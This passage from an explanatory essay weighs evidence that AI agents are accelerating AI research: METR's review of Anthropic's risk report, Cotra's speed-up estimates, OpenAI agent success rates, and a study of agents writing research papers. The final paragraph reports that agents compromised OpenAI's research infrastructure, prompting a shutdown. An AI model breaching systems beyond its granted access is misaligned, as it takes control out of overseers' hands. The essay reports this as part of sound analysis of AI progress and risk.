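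Salvaggio mentions that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which might have led it to welcome a report of rapid progress. It also had a reason to prefer a lower number. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic crosses a threshold in its safety policy when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.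 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Whether a doubling is the start of a runaway

A runaway requires the rate of progress to keep rising, not just to double once. METR's main figure compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it, so it can't show whether the pace is still rising. Because the data cover only one year and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, the first year of a runaway would look much like a one-time change of speed.

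Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more training compute. Write *s* for the growth that software contributes, *h* for the growth that training compute contributes, and *s*′ for the software growth needed to double the total while *h* stays the same. Then *s*′ + *h* = 2(*s* + *h*), so

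$$\frac{s'}{s} = 2 + \frac{h}{s}.$$

Software progress must now be three times as fast if software and compute used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if software contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra arrived at the same range but widened it to between two and three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, in which case the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She therefore guessed that the speed-up in labour has to be about ten times. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve.

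The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for four-fifths, a threefold gain in software progress would require only a fourfold speed-up in labour instead of a ninefold one. If ten is right, AI has made researchers ten times as fast but the company's progress only twice as fast, which shows how much the rest of the process slows the loop. Cotra drew a more alarming conclusion, writing that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her reasoning never involves a model altering itself, and if her prediction came true, it would support Good's view or Hanson's at least as well as Yudkowsky's.

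### How often the agents succeed

In a sequel published on 18 November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of jobs writing inference code, which runs finished models for users.

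An average of 46% still leaves people with a lot to do, because research tasks depend on one another. If a project consists of four such tasks in a row, and success at each is independent of the others, agents will get through all four unaided about 4% of the time:

$$0.46^4 \approx 0.045.$$

A person who steps in at each failure can keep the project going, and OpenAI's researchers work roughly this way. In mid-August, the median researcher there used more than $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Udinmwen reported in November that some used as much as $23,000 worth.

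In OpenAI's September figures, success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but an AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded the uncertain ones. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. The rise understates the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, but overstates it if researchers learned which tasks agents do well. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks over time, which favours the first possibility.

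Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these models, too, are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills are becoming harder to measure.

### Tests of research judgment

Recursive improvement could continue for some time with agents doing the engineering and people choosing the direction. How much people slow it down depends partly on whether agents can take over choosing the direction too.

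Agents already do well on tasks that a program can score. Kirgis and colleagues mention tests in which agents beat human experts, for instance at improving the training of small language models, but somebody else had already chosen the agents' goal.

In their own study, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a less structured problem. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how a language model's personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as they would conference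 submissions, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas.

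The agents went wrong when those ideas failed. On the question about tables, the agent tried six approaches and abandoned them all within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector was possible. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original study, compared this to a proof by example. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

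The machines followed clear instructions but did poorly when they had to decide what mattered. Someone who believes that only a conscious mind can understand a problem might have predicted this. But Kirgis and colleagues had earlier run the same model without extended reasoning, and it did worse, skimming the literature and writing even less clearly. If more computation improves the result, some of the trouble is an ordinary lack of ability. The study gives no way to tell whether consciousness would fix the rest.

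The claim that improvers need a self-model has better support. Both agents ended with less than half of their model budget spent, although they could check it at any time and had instructions to use what remained. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge what they can do in an hour because they learned from human writing. An agent can reread and revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon, which no person can do, but these agents didn't seem to realise it. Some of this is easy to correct from outside. When the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary program restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent then made the opposite mistake and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, and its paper had most of the same faults.

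The researchers also gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of their trial runs and asked it to change the scaffold to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single case and swapped rules around without addressing the underlying problems. The self-rewriting agents of 2025 and 2026 did much better at similar work, but most of them could score each change on a set of tasks. Fable 5 had to judge from the logs what had gone wrong in the research, and its judgment had the same weaknesses as that of the agents it was trying to help. The result is discouraging for anyone who expects a runaway to start with an AI rewriting itself, though it concerns one attempt by a model whose abilities in frontier AI research Anthropic had deliberately limited.

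The study's sample of two papers is very small. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, which they disclose. Their most important reservation is that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from raising scores that a machine can check, agents might speed it up greatly without ever writing a paper worth accepting. METR's finding of a doubling on well-specified tasks is therefore compatible with the two rejections.

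### What the "self" refers to

Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, where each pass adds distortion until only noise is left. Today's agents are copies with the same training, so he expects them to converge on the same ideas unless something supplies variety. Something also has to provide a signal of whether the system is improving, and change that signal when it stops being useful. He cites the study by Kirgis and colleagues as an example of machines repeating themselves when nobody redirects them.

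Salvaggio's objection is strong against a loop with no people in it, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes having such a loop. At OpenAI, people choose the problems and judge the results, which adds the variety and changes of signal that Salvaggio thinks are missing. His objection will matter more if the companies take people out. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it would work under human supervision.

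The companies and their critics mostly use the phrase in its broad sense. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the Kirgis study, defines it as the automation of AI research using AI agents. The model these agents improve is usually a later one. If anything improves itself, it is the company, with its staff, its computers and several generations of models. That fits the view that a group could bring about the Singularity better than it fits the idea of a single mind, although Vinge's definition requires surpassing people in every intellectual respect, which no company yet does.

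Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 provide a rough test of whether the "self" in self-improvement is a single model or the wider research system. On 7 August the company found preliminary evidence that its model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%. Growth in reinforcement learning on other models made up about 85% of the loss, so the total hardly changed even with the most advanced model largely excluded.

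An earlier intervention had a much larger effect. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service where training ran, then restored it with tighter restrictions. The amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, and for two weeks the company paused it on the latest models it planned to release.
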